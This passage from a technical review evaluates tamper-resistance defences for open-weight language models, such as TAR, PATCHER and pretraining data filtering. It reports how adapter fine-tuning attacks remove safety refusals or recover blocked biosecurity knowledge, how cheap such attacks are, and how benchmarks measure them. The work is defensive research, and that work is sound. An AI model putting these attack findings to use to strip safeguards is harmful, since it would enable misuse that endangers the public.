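| CTRAP | 1 | 3,375 steps, by outsiders | 7B to 8B | Little lasting resistance |
| SDD | 0 | 3,375 steps, by outsiders | 7B to 8B | Little lasting resistance |
| SEAM | 0 | – | 1B to 8B | Defeated without fine-tuning |

Zloczower and colleagues ran the 3,375-step tests. They applied six defences, not including TAR or SEAM, to four chat models. They then attacked each defended model by training adapters at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run. For Booster and CTRAP, T/K was 3,375.

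All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the smallest was only 0.02, so the result is less decisive than it sounds. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

The attack's data and objective never changed, so a more sophisticated attack can't explain these results. Some of the defences may have offered almost no resistance to attacks of any length. Harmfulness mostly rose over the same stretch of training in defended and undefended models, and the earliest measurements fell in a warmup period when neither had changed much, so the results don't show that the defences worked at first and then failed.

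The clearest exception was VAA, which concentrates on the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. On one model, Zephyr, harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but the defended model scored 0.425 for general ability at release, compared with 0.664 without the defence. Each result comes from a single seed.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous text out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. These models substantially resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

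This defence simulates no attack, so it has no training horizon, and it does not depend on hiding knowledge from particular optimisers or schedules. By Deeb and Roger's definition, a fact that appears nowhere in the training data is absent from the weights. An attacker therefore has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable text and enough training. By contrast, an attacker on TAR's biosecurity model could recover much of the knowledge by training on the retain set.

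The attack budget of 300 million tokens was large by the standards of this research, but the computation cost little. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about $26 at the GPU prices used earlier. The filtered models are therefore expensive to attack mainly if good text is hard to get.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, although it also removed many harmless documents. They also report that a filtered model can still answer questions about biological threats when somebody gives it a textbook or paper containing the answers. They add that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for narrow topics or for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and that one attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering therefore can't replace TAR, PATCHER or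 SEAM for protecting refusals, and it can't help a model that has already finished pre-training.

### Thousands of examples or thousands of steps

A change of units explains part of the gap between the thousands of steps that developers claim and the several hundred that outsiders confirm. Hossain and colleagues attribute the larger figures to Casper and colleagues, who gave them as thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* and used steps only for the confirmed figure.

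Each step uses a batch of examples, so with 16 examples per batch, 5,000 examples make about 310 steps and 50,000 make about 3,100. The smaller claims may therefore cover attacks no longer than those against which outsiders have confirmed resistance.

The larger claims exceed it, and the first version of the TAR paper claimed 5,000 actual steps. Developers also usually report the longest attack that failed, while outside red teams keep changing the attack until one succeeds.

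### What TamperBench found

TamperBench tests every model against the same nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as an ordinary user might, and six fine-tune it on harmful text. The ninth alters the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For each fine-tuning attack, TamperBench tries 40 configurations, allows runs of up to 1,024 steps, and rejects any result that reduces the model's general ability by more than a tenth.

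The 21 models include TAR's public release, which was the hardest of five defended Llama models to make harmful. The worst attack on it scored 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Across the malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

Yet the TAR model was barely competent before any attack. It scored 18% on a difficult test with ten options per question, while the undefended model scored about 45%. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%. The limit on lost ability is relative to each model's own starting point, so an attack on TAR counted as successful if the model kept a score of about 16%.

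Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered the average malicious score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general ability to below random guessing, and harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

One of their experiments is directly relevant to short simulated attacks. They weakened the adapter attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR to resist it. The tuning worked quite well in some cases, reducing harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on one model and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on another. When they attacked the tuned models at full strength, every harmfulness score was at least 0.82.

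Resistance to the weak attack therefore didn't carry over to the strong one, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of length. Although the strong attack could run for 16 times as many steps, it also used far more harmful data, and its search could select a short run.

Preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no safer. The most harmful results were 0.88 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. TamperBench has so far measured only refusals, so it doesn't show how well defences such as TAR's original biosecurity safeguard keep knowledge blocked.

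### TamperTest's score

TamperTest, the framework by Dahlgren and Muhamed, does test blocked knowledge, and follows it throughout the attack. It attacks a model for 500 steps and tests it every 100. Safety is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score combines them as

(1/T) · ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt

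with the integral running from step 0 to step T. (The published formula leaves out the 1/T, but the published scores are all below 1, so they must be averages.) Multiplying the two at each step prevents a defence from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another.

TAR scored lowest of the eleven models because of its low capability. Its score is 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text, both well below the next-lowest score of 0.194. Guessing every answer among four options would score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, so the TAR model did worse than random guessing.

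The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret. Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, came first with 0.358. A model scores higher if it has more general ability and knows less biology, regardless of whether a safeguard caused that lack of knowledge or an attack changed it. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, and an undefended but newer version of Llama scored 0.316. That difference means very little, because each test had only 100 questions, which gives a single accuracy figure an uncertainty of about five percentage points.

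Averaging over the run also rewards delay, which an attacker may not care about. A defence that holds for 400 steps and then collapses scores well, as Dahlgren and Muhamed intend, because it delayed the attacker longer than one that failed at step 50. But the attacker ends up with the same model in both cases. The 100-step interval is also too coarse to show when many failures happen. In the retest by Rosati and colleagues, ordinary unlearning usually failed within 40 steps.

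### Who pays for a ruined model

TamperBench doesn't count attacks that destroy too much of a model's general ability, so a model that collapses under attack helps the defence. In TamperTest, the same collapse lowers the defence's score.

The argument for counting a collapse as a success is that an attacker wants a model that is both harmful and useful. If harmful training always destroys the model's usefulness, the safeguard has worked, and self-destructive defences aim for this result. The objection is that honest users also fine-tune open-weight models. They could trigger the same collapse if some harmful examples slipped into their data, and a defence may also make harmless training less effective.

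Whether losing the ability helps the defender depends on when the loss occurs. A loss at release affects everyone who uses the model, and a loss during harmless fine-tuning affects honest developers. The loss is a clear gain for the defender only when it is confined to harmful training. This argument gives little support to TAR, because much of its loss was already present at release.

Self-destruction has a better case in principle, but it doesn't reliably happen. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked CTRAP on Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. The model lost about 13% of its general ability, which few attackers would consider ruinous. That loss narrowly exceeds TamperBench's 10% limit, though the two use different ability tests.

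PATCHER may have a drawback that wouldn't show up in a test of the released model. After full-parameter training on data that was mostly school mathematics, a PATCHER model solved 29.6% of the test problems. When trained with adapters at the same learning rate, it solved only 17% to 20%. The suggested explanation is that a model trained to ignore changes in its weights also responds less to small, useful ones, although adapters may simply have learned less at that rate. If the suggested explanation is right, it would matter to the many users who can't afford full-parameter training.

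A fair test would therefore report general ability at release, after harmless fine-tuning and after the attack, instead of combining them into one score.

### What a test should report

A tester needs the attacker's results at many lengths, including some close to K, to find out how far resistance extends beyond the simulated attacks. Zloczower and colleagues cite a guideline from research on adversarial examples, which is to check that doubling an attack's length doesn't make it more successful. The same check works for fine-tuning, and a full curve of results by attack length shows where the check starts to fail.

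Testing checkpoints from one long attack isn't enough to measure resistance to shorter ones. In a 3,375-step attack, the learning rate warms up over the first few hundred steps, so the model at step 300 may be much less harmful than one produced by a good 300-step attack. The tester should run a separate attack at each length, tuned for that length.

Attacks also have to be tuned to each defence. TAR's biosecurity model resisted many optimisers but not an attack with a gentler start, while PATCHER did very well against one optimiser and badly against another. A single standard attack would favour whichever defence it happened to be weak against. The defences need fair tuning too. TAR had a third of its usual training in the PATCHER experiments, so that comparison is weak evidence of how well TAR works.

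TamperBench keeps the strongest attack from 40 trials. That attack may have won partly by luck, so its score may overstate what its settings usually achieve. The tester can check this by repeating the attack with several new seeds. The report should include the worst run for the defence, as Qi and colleagues recommend, and the share of runs that succeed, as a measure of the attacker's effort. The PATCHER paper used five seeds but reported only averages and standard deviations.

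The loss during an attack can look settled long before it is, as it did with SOPHON. A high, flat loss is therefore not a reason to stop the attack unless continuing would take more resources than the attacker's alternatives.

A baseline without the blocked knowledge makes that limit concrete. Adapting Henderson and colleagues' measure of an attacker's advantage from examples to compute gives

advantage(C) = best score from the released weights − best score from the baseline

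where both attackers have the same compute, C. If the advantage is zero or less at every C up to the cost of training a comparable model, the defence has made the released weights worthless for the blocked task. For a small model the baseline can start from random weights. For a large one, a filtered model like those in *Deep Ignorance* is more practical, because it keeps its general ability and lacks only the forbidden subject. None of the tests of TAR, PATCHER or the self-destructive defences described here included such a model. They compared the defended model with others that had already learned the material, which can show a delay but not whether anything was removed.

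Testing to this standard would be affordable for models of this size. Suppose a tester repeatedly doubles the attack length from 64 steps to 4,096, tries 40 configurations at each length, and repeats the best configuration at each length with five new seeds. That makes 315 runs and about 366,000 steps, which would cost roughly $700 at the GPU prices used earlier, not counting the time to score the models.
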